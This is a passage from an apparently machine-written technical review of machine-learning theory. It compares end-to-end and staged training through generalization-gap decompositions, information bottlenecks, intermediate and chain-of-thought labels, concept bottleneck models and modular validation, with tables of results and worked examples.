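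The table gives results for several models in percentage points. SimCLRv2 is a later version of SimCLR, AMDIM compares features from different layers across distorted copies, and BigBiGAN learns its encoder alongside an image generator. "Distorted copies" means the decoder was trained on ten altered versions of each image.

| Model and dataset | Gap | Robustness | Memorization | Rationality | Theorem's bound | Test accuracy |
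|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 15.75 | 92.00 |
| AMDIM, CIFAR-10 | 6.68 | 2.08 | 5.69 | 0.00 | 70.52 | 87.38 |
| SimCLRv2, ImageNet | 11.02 | 0.74 | 7.51 | 2.78 | not computed | 76.72 |
| SimCLRv2, ImageNet, distorted copies | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 47.90 | 77.24 |
| BigBiGAN, ImageNet | 29.60 | 3.13 | 25.19 | 1.27 | not computed | 50.24 |

Memorization accounts for most of the larger gaps. The theorem's bound is often far above the measured memorization gap, but it is below 100% for most of the models tested on CIFAR-10, which is unusual for networks of this size.

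The two SimCLRv2 rows also show why the gap can be misleading. Training the decoder on distorted copies reduced the gap from 11.02 to 0.63 points, but test accuracy rose by only half a point. Nearly all of the reduction came from training accuracy, which fell from 87.7% to 77.9%, partly because distorted images are harder to classify.

Networks trained end to end behave differently under label noise. If a network fits every noisy label, its accuracy on the mislabelled examples is zero, so the memorization gap is at least 95 points at η = 0.05. The decomposition is then nearly vacuous, even though the actual generalization gap may be modest. Bansal and colleagues quote an earlier result for one such network, which had 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. When all the labels were random, that network fitted 100% of them, while the self-supervised models fitted only about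 15% to 25%.

The theorem doesn't bound the rationality gap, and without that bound the method can fail completely. For example, a variant of the memorizing encoder from the section on mutual information needs no labels and produces excellent latents for the training inputs but zero for every other input. A simple decoder then has a small memorization gap, and the whole failure appears in the rationality gap.

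Measuring the rationality gap requires test accuracy, which a developer could use to calculate the generalization gap directly. The decomposition is therefore more useful for explaining a generalization gap than for guaranteeing a small one in advance.

Bansal and colleagues argue that sensible methods should have a small rationality gap, because a wrong label shouldn't help a model more than no label at all. To support this, they prove that if a method has a positive rationality gap, a developer can raise its test accuracy by adding each new input to the training set with a random label, retraining the model and using its answer for that input. The improvement is roughly the size of the gap, but every prediction then requires training the model from scratch.

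## One-stage and two-stage training on the same task

A developer who has no related tasks or unlabelled data can still train the encoder first, on the task's own labels or on extra labels for some intermediate quantity. This separate first stage adds information about the task only if it uses extra labels, but even without them it can change which latent the training finds and how much computation is needed to find it.

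### Three sources of excess loss

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, split the test loss into parts that belong to different stages. In their model, the encoder computes features F from the input, and a compressor turns F into the latent U, possibly with added noise. The decoder then assigns a probability to each label. The excess loss is the expected test cross-entropy minus H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains even when the whole input is known. It equals

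I(X;Y|F) + I(F;Y|U) + decoder mismatch

The first term, the representation loss, is the label information the features leave out. The second, the compression loss, is the label information the compressor discards. The third, the decoder mismatch, is the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities given U to the probabilities the decoder assigns. None of the three can be negative, so a later stage cannot make up for information lost in an earlier one.

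As an illustration, suppose the input consists of two fair, independent bits, A and B, and the label is A XOR B, which is 1 when the bits differ. The table gives the three losses, calculated in nats, for four models.

| Features | Latent | Decoder | Representation loss | Compression loss | Decoder mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Best possible | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| A XOR B | A XOR B, flipped 10% of the time | Best possible | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
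| A and B | A and B | Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A XOR B | A XOR B | Best possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the first row is wrong half the time, because A alone gives no information about the label. Yet its expected generalization gap is zero with a decoder fixed in advance, and only about 0.006 with a decoder fitted to 10,000 examples. An encoder trained on the label can keep the XOR instead, as in the last row, and reach zero error.

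In the third row, the latent contains everything, but logistic regression can only add up weighted inputs. Neither bit alone is related to the label, so the best prediction logistic regression can make is a probability of one half for each label.

The decomposition shows whether overfitting increases representation loss or decoder mismatch. The memorizing encoder from the section on mutual information makes no training errors, but it gives nearly every new input the same latent, so its representation loss is close to the maximum. If a decoder memorizes the training set behind a pass-through encoder, the overfitting increases decoder mismatch instead. The decomposition doesn't include the training error, and a developer can't compute the decomposition exactly without knowing the true distribution.

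### Freezing features learned from the same labels

Tavakoli and Bose also compared one-stage and two-stage training using the same labels for both. Their two-stage method trains a convolutional network as an ordinary classifier and freezes it. It then fits a small compressor and decoder, which receive only the network's ten class probabilities, with a bottleneck penalty of weight β. The one-stage method trains a variational information bottleneck end to end. They used 5,000 images from each of four datasets, eight values of β and ten random seeds.

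The two-stage method averaged 65.6% accuracy across datasets and values of β, compared with 57.3% for end-to-end training. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. The penalized loss is the test cross-entropy plus β times the measured penalty, calculated here from the published averages.

| β | Accuracy, two-stage | Accuracy, end-to-end | Penalized loss, two-stage | Penalized loss, end-to-end |
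|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 58.7% | 58.0% | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| 0.07 | 55.9% | 50.2% | 1.79 | 1.68 |
| 0.26 | 46.2% | 26.7% | 2.14 | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 29.1% | 10.3% | 2.30 | 2.30 |

End-to-end training was mostly better at minimizing the penalized loss it was trained on. At β = 0.26, its penalized loss was lower than the two-stage method's, but its accuracy was almost 20 points worse. At β = 0.5, its latent had become constant, which barely increased the penalized loss. Much of the difference in accuracy therefore comes from penalties too strong for the task. With the best β for each method, the two-stage advantage shrinks to between 0.3 points on MNIST and 4.0 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

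The two-stage method used 7.7 times fewer arithmetic operations and about half the training time, because it trained the large network once for all eight values of β. A developer who needs only one value of β would save little.

Freezing can work in theory because, if the features lose no label information, some compressor acting on them reaches the optimum of the information bottleneck objective for every β. The guarantee weakens quickly when the features do lose information. The researchers roughly estimate the representation loss on MNIST at 0.009 nats, and at that loss their theorem allows the objective to be up to 0.39 nats worse. This bound is larger than the cross-entropy of either method at small β.

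### Compressing for a particular decoder

The third row of the XOR table is a case where mutual information gives no warning, because the latent is fully informative and the decoder still can't use it. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, therefore define both relevance and compression relative to a chosen family of decoders, such as linear classifiers. They place two requirements on the latent:

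- Some decoder in the family achieves the lowest loss that any latent would allow.
- No decoder in the family can distinguish between examples with the same label.

To enforce the second requirement, they give the examples within each class arbitrary labels and train a few extra decoders to predict these labels. The encoder receives the reversed gradient from these decoders, so it learns representations from which they can't predict the labels. With linear decoders, the XOR bit meets both requirements, while the pair (A, B) fails the first.

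Their Theorem 1 assumes that the input determines the label and that the encoder meets both requirements exactly. Every decoder in the family that minimizes the training loss then achieves the lowest possible expected test loss, because it cannot treat a training example differently from a new example with the same label.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the encoder is optimal, and finding an optimal encoder requires the true distribution. On the training set alone, the memorizing encoder also meets both requirements. Dubois and colleagues bound the error of estimating their objective from a sample, but for K classes the bound includes a term, β ln K, that doesn't shrink with more data. At β = 10, roughly the largest useful value in one of their experiments, this term is 23 nats for ten classes. They leave open whether a guarantee exists for encoders that are only approximately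 optimal.

Because the theorem concerns every decoder that fits the training data, the researchers searched in their experiments for one that fitted it well but did badly on the test set. The worst decoder they found had a test loss of 10.23 nats without regularization, 1.90 with dropout, 1.82 with a variational information bottleneck and 1.41 with their method. In ordinary training, without this search, their method did slightly worse than dropout.

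They also found that the best encoder for a given decoder was one trained for the same decoder family. An encoder trained for a wide decoder can leave the classes too mixed for a narrow decoder to separate. A developer who trains in two stages therefore has to know the decoder family in advance, whereas end-to-end training fits the encoder to its decoder automatically.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

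A network can easily learn the XOR of two bits from the final label. With more bits this becomes very hard, and intermediate labels can help. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies inputs of d random bits. The label is the parity of an unknown half of the bits, meaning whether that half contains an odd or even number of ones. The intermediate labels are the parities of pairs of bits in that half, then of groups of four, and so on up to the answer. For d = 32, each example has 15 labels, including the final one.

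A simple recurrent network trained with these labels provably learns the task in a number of steps polynomial in d, while gradient descent on the final labels alone needs exponentially many. In experiments, a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate labels but had learned nothing after two million steps without them.

The advantage here is computational. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, and a wrong choice agrees with the true label on half of all inputs. With 95% probability, 34 examples with final labels are enough to rule out every wrong choice. If the labels contain no noise, Gaussian elimination can find the right choice quickly. The difficulty is therefore specific to gradient-based training. Wies and colleagues note that their lower bound doesn't apply to stochastic gradient descent from specially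 constructed starting values.

They also prove, more generally, that the network can learn any function computable in polynomial time if it gets enough intermediate labels. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from the final labels alone. But the intermediate labels are the values of all the gates in a circuit that computes the function, so whoever supplies them must already have an algorithm for the task.

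In this work, a single network learns the intermediate and final labels together. The benefit comes from the extra labels and doesn't require training in separate stages.

### Do observed steps save examples?

Reasoning in language models has a similar structure, because the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, model this as one unknown function applied T times. Each application adds a bit to the text so far, and the last bit is the answer. If the function comes from a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed for an error of ε is, up to smaller factors, at most

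- dT/ε when the learner receives only the answers
- d·log T/ε when it receives all the steps

The difference comes from counting the ways the class can behave, as in the section on output labels. If the learner has all the steps of n examples, only the function's behavior on nT known strings matters. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class can behave in at most about (enT/d)^d ways on these strings, and the logarithm of this bound grows with T like d·log T. If the steps are hidden, each example has up to 2^T possible continuations, so T appears in the exponent and the logarithm grows like dT.

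Joshi and colleagues show that for some classes, no method that gets only the answers can avoid the factor of T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates this lower bound for steps with more than two possible values. For other classes, training on the steps saves few examples or none. A finite class of size N needs about (ln N)/ε examples in both settings, whatever T is.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) have since improved the results for both kinds of training in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They prove that the number of examples needn't depend on T when the learner observes the steps. If the learner sees only the answers, the number can grow with T at essentially any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. No single dimension like the VC dimension can predict whether this growth will be slower than linear.

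Their constant for observed steps can be much larger than d because it involves the product of d and a "dual" VC dimension, which can be as large as 2^(d+1), or 2,048 for d = 10. In that worst case, the older bound with log T is smaller for any realistic number of steps. For linear classifiers, however, Hanneke and colleagues get a bound of order d/ε, the same as for a single step.

Observing the intermediate steps can reduce the number of examples needed without reducing the number of labels. A learner that sees only answers needs about dT examples in the worst case, with one label each, while a learner that also sees the steps needs about d examples with T labels each. Both need about dT labels, so if labeling a step takes as much effort as labeling an answer, the total labeling effort is about the same.

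The saving in computation can be more important. Joshi and colleagues study functions that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold. Linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time when the steps are observed, but with only the answers, no polynomial-time method can do much better than guessing, under a standard assumption that certain circuits are hard to learn. Joshi and colleagues don't know whether observed steps also reduce the number of examples needed in this case.

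Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how informative the steps themselves are. Consider every model whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each one, take −ln of the probability that its steps and its answer both match the correct ones. The CoT information, I(ε), is the smallest of these values. A model with a larger error than ε then fits n training examples with probability at most e^(−n·I(ε)). For a finite class of N models, a union bound gives a sufficient number of examples:

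n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

Suppose there are a million models, ε is 1% and δ is 5%. The learner needs about 1,670 examples if it sees only the answers. If every model that gets at least 1% of answers wrong also gets steps wrong on half of the inputs, I(ε) is 0.69 and 25 examples that include the steps are enough.

Because I(ε) is a minimum, a single model can remove this advantage. A model that reproduces every step correctly but gets the final answer wrong 1% of the time brings I(ε) back to about 0.01. Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds in terms of the CoT information, and the number of examples needed in their simulations closely matched the theory.

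### Checking the parts separately

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) made an earlier argument for dividing a task into parts. For self-driving cars, it compared a single network that maps camera images to steering commands with a system of separate modules for tasks such as detecting vehicles and lanes. It concluded that training the single network end to end can need exponentially more examples.

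The proof concerns the number of examples needed to validate a finished system. To confirm a failure rate of one in a billion by direct testing, a developer needs on the order of a billion test examples. If a failure requires three components to fail at once, and these failures are nearly independent, the developer can instead bound each component's failure rate separately and multiply the bounds. If no component fails in a million tests, each rate is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, with 95% confidence overall. The bound on the joint failure rate is then about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, using the paper's example factor of 1.1 per component to allow for slight dependence.

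The method needs fewer samples only if the components fail independently. If a snowstorm disables all three once in a million situations, a developer without further knowledge would need on the order of a million tests to discover these joint failures. The method also requires labels that show when each component has failed. It doesn't require modules trained on separate tasks, since a developer could apply the same reasoning to several complete end-to-end systems that back each other up.

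### Errors that pass between stages

The multiplication above works for components that back each other up. In an encoder–decoder model, each stage feeds the next, so one error can be enough to spoil the output.

Wies and colleagues bound this effect for their step-by-step networks. During training, each step receives the correct results of earlier steps, but on new data it receives the network's own results. The final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates on correct inputs. For the 15 steps of the 32-bit parity task, an error rate of 1% per step gives a bound of 15%. If the errors are independent, the actual rate is 13%, because two wrong parities can cancel out. With 1,000 steps, the error rate per step would have to be at most 0.001% to guarantee a final error rate of at most 1%.

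A decoder trained only on correct intermediate values can also rely on values that the encoder often gets wrong. Suppose one intermediate value always equals the label, but the encoder gets it wrong 20% of the time. Another agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the encoder always gets it right. A decoder fitted to the correct values will use only the first and be wrong on 20% of new inputs. A decoder fitted to the encoder's outputs will use the second and be wrong on 10%, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. End-to-end training makes this adjustment automatically, and developers using two-stage training can make it by fitting the decoder to the encoder's outputs.

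### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, the intermediate values are concepts that people can interpret. To grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, for example, the encoder predicts clinical findings and a linear decoder turns these into a grade. Doctors have to label both the findings and the grade for each training image.

*Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) analyzes a linear version trained jointly on both kinds of label. It uses Bayesian prediction, which averages over all plausible parameters. The paper defines generalization error as the KL divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one, so it measures error on new data, not the gap between test and training error. With n training examples, this error is about λ/n for large n, where λ is a constant called the learning coefficient.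 λ is half the number of parameters if the data determine every parameter, but it can be smaller in an ordinary linear network because many combinations of weights give the same function.

Hayashi and Sawada find that a concept bottleneck greatly changes this behavior, whereas a network that predicts the concepts as additional outputs behaves much like an ordinary one. With N inputs, K non-redundant concepts and M outputs, labelled concepts determine all K(M + N) weights, so λ is K(M + N)/2. For 100 inputs, ten concepts and one output, λ is 505, compared with 50 for an ordinary linear network predicting the same output.

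The concept bottleneck's λ also includes errors in predicting the concepts, so this doesn't mean that the bottleneck is ten times worse at the task. The error on the final output alone can be lower than without concepts. In an illustrative calculation with the same dimensions, if the concepts and the output each have noise of variance 1 and the squares of the decoder's weights add up to 1, the output error is about 27.5/n with concept labels and 50/n without. With almost noiseless concept labels, it approaches 5/n, as if the developer had to learn only the decoder's ten weights.

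All of this assumes that the concepts include everything relevant to the output. If the doctors' list omits a feature that matters, the concept model has a representation loss that more data can't remove. Suppose the omission adds 0.005 nats of error and the concept labels are almost noiseless. The concept model's error is then about 0.005 + 5/n, compared with 50/n for the ordinary network, so the concept model is better only up to about 9,000 examples.

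One response is to leave part of the latent free. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) analyzes models in which only some latent coordinates must match labelled concepts, and finds that they outperform ordinary concept bottleneck models. The free coordinates can carry information that the concepts miss, but people can no longer interpret the whole latent.

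### Bottleneck width and unseen rotations

The results so far concern new data from the training distribution. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether a bottleneck also helps with data from a different distribution. They simulated six systems, such as the Lorenz attractor, each described by three changing numbers. They then used random rotations to place each three-dimensional path in a ten-dimensional space, and added some noise. They trained a network to predict the next point on the path.

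The network had a fixed recurrent part, a trained bottleneck layer and a linear readout. The researchers trained it on some of the systems under several rotations, then tested it on the same systems under new rotations and on systems left out of training. It generalized to both with the bottleneck layer, but without it the network fitted the training data and failed both tests.

Rajpal and Goodman conclude that an explicit bottleneck is necessary for this kind of generalization. However, the bottleneck is also the only layer they trained by backpropagation, so removing it takes away both the learned representation and the limit on its size. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

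The results for different widths suggest that the benefit did not come from limiting the bottleneck's size. The test loss fell as the bottleneck widened to ten units, the input dimension, and rose slightly after that. Narrower bottlenecks did worse because a fixed linear readout from k units can only produce points in a k-dimensional part of the output space, while random rotations spread the paths over all ten dimensions. With three units, the readout would miss about 70% of the variation on average, however well the encoder had identified the three underlying numbers.

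At the best width, the latents still varied mainly in about three dimensions, so the network had learned a compact representation even though no narrow layer forced it to.

### When each way of training has the advantage

The table assumes that the developer has no data from other tasks. "Intermediate labels" includes methods that learn the intermediate and final labels together.

| Condition | Favored training | Main reason |
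|---|---|---|
| Only final labels are available, and training already fits them well | End-to-end | The encoder adapts to the decoder that will use it |
| The developer needs models at many penalty strengths | Two-stage, with frozen features | The large encoder needs training only once |
| Gradient descent can't learn the task from final labels, but somebody can label the steps | Intermediate labels | Much less computation |
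| Inputs are scarce, and wrong models usually make visible mistakes in the steps | Intermediate labels | Fewer examples, though each needs more labels |
| The concepts are complete and accurately labelled, and the training set is small | Concept bottleneck | Mainly the decoder's weights remain to be learned |
| The concepts omit something relevant, and the training set is large | End-to-end | More data can't remove the representation loss |
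| The encoder often gets the intermediate values wrong | End-to-end, or a decoder fitted to the encoder's outputs | The decoder can learn which values to trust |
| Failures must be extremely rare, and backup components fail almost independently | Separate modules | The developer can validate each component with far fewer tests |
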